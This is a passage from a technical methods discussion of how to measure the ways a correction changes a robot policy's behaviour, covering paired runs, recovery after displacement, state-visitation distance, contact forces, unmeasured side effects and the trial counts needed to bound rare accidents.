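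A correction can make the robot faster, as it did for Kim and colleagues. If two robots follow the same path at different speeds, comparing their positions at equal times shows a large gap. Experimenters should therefore compare the paths by progress along the task and report the difference in speed separately.

Paired runs can also show how the base policy responds after a correction displaces the robot. An experimenter can apply the correction for ten steps, switch it off and record how the gap to the uncorrected run changes. If a gap of 10 mm shrinks to 8 mm and then 6.4 mm, the base policy removes 20% of the gap per step, and small corrections have only a local effect. If the gap grows, $\alpha$ offers little control over the trajectory. The test takes little effort and requires no access to the base policy's internals, but it has to cover every phase of the task, since a robot may recover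 well in free space and badly during contact.

Comparing which states the robot visits gives a broader measure. An experimenter can divide the workspace into cells, record the share of time each policy spends in each cell, and take half the sum of the absolute differences. The result runs from 0 to 1, and it can be small even when the change is important. If the corrected robot spends 3% of its time above a laptop that the base policy always avoids, that may add only 0.03. A list of places that only the corrected robot visits would reveal the change. For states with many dimensions, researchers can train a classifier to distinguish runs of the two policies. Accuracy clearly above 50% on new runs means that the behaviour has changed.

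Position measurements alone can't show how hard a gripper presses at contact, because it can press much harder against a rigid socket while barely moving. Experimenters should therefore record the peak force and the total time at high force for both the base policy and the corrected one. They should also count automatic stops for both. Liu and colleagues did not count them for the base policy alone.

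The last group of measurements covers outcomes that the reward doesn't measure, such as dropped objects, collisions, disturbed neighbouring objects and, in tests like VLaRL's instruction test, reaching for the wrong object. Experimenters should also record the outcome from each starting state with and without the correction, because the correction can turn some failures into successes and an equal number of successes into failures, leaving the success rate unchanged.

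Measuring how often rare accidents happen requires many more trials than robot experiments usually include. If a robot drops nothing in 20 runs, the true rate of drops could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 runs without a drop to bring that upper limit down to 1%.
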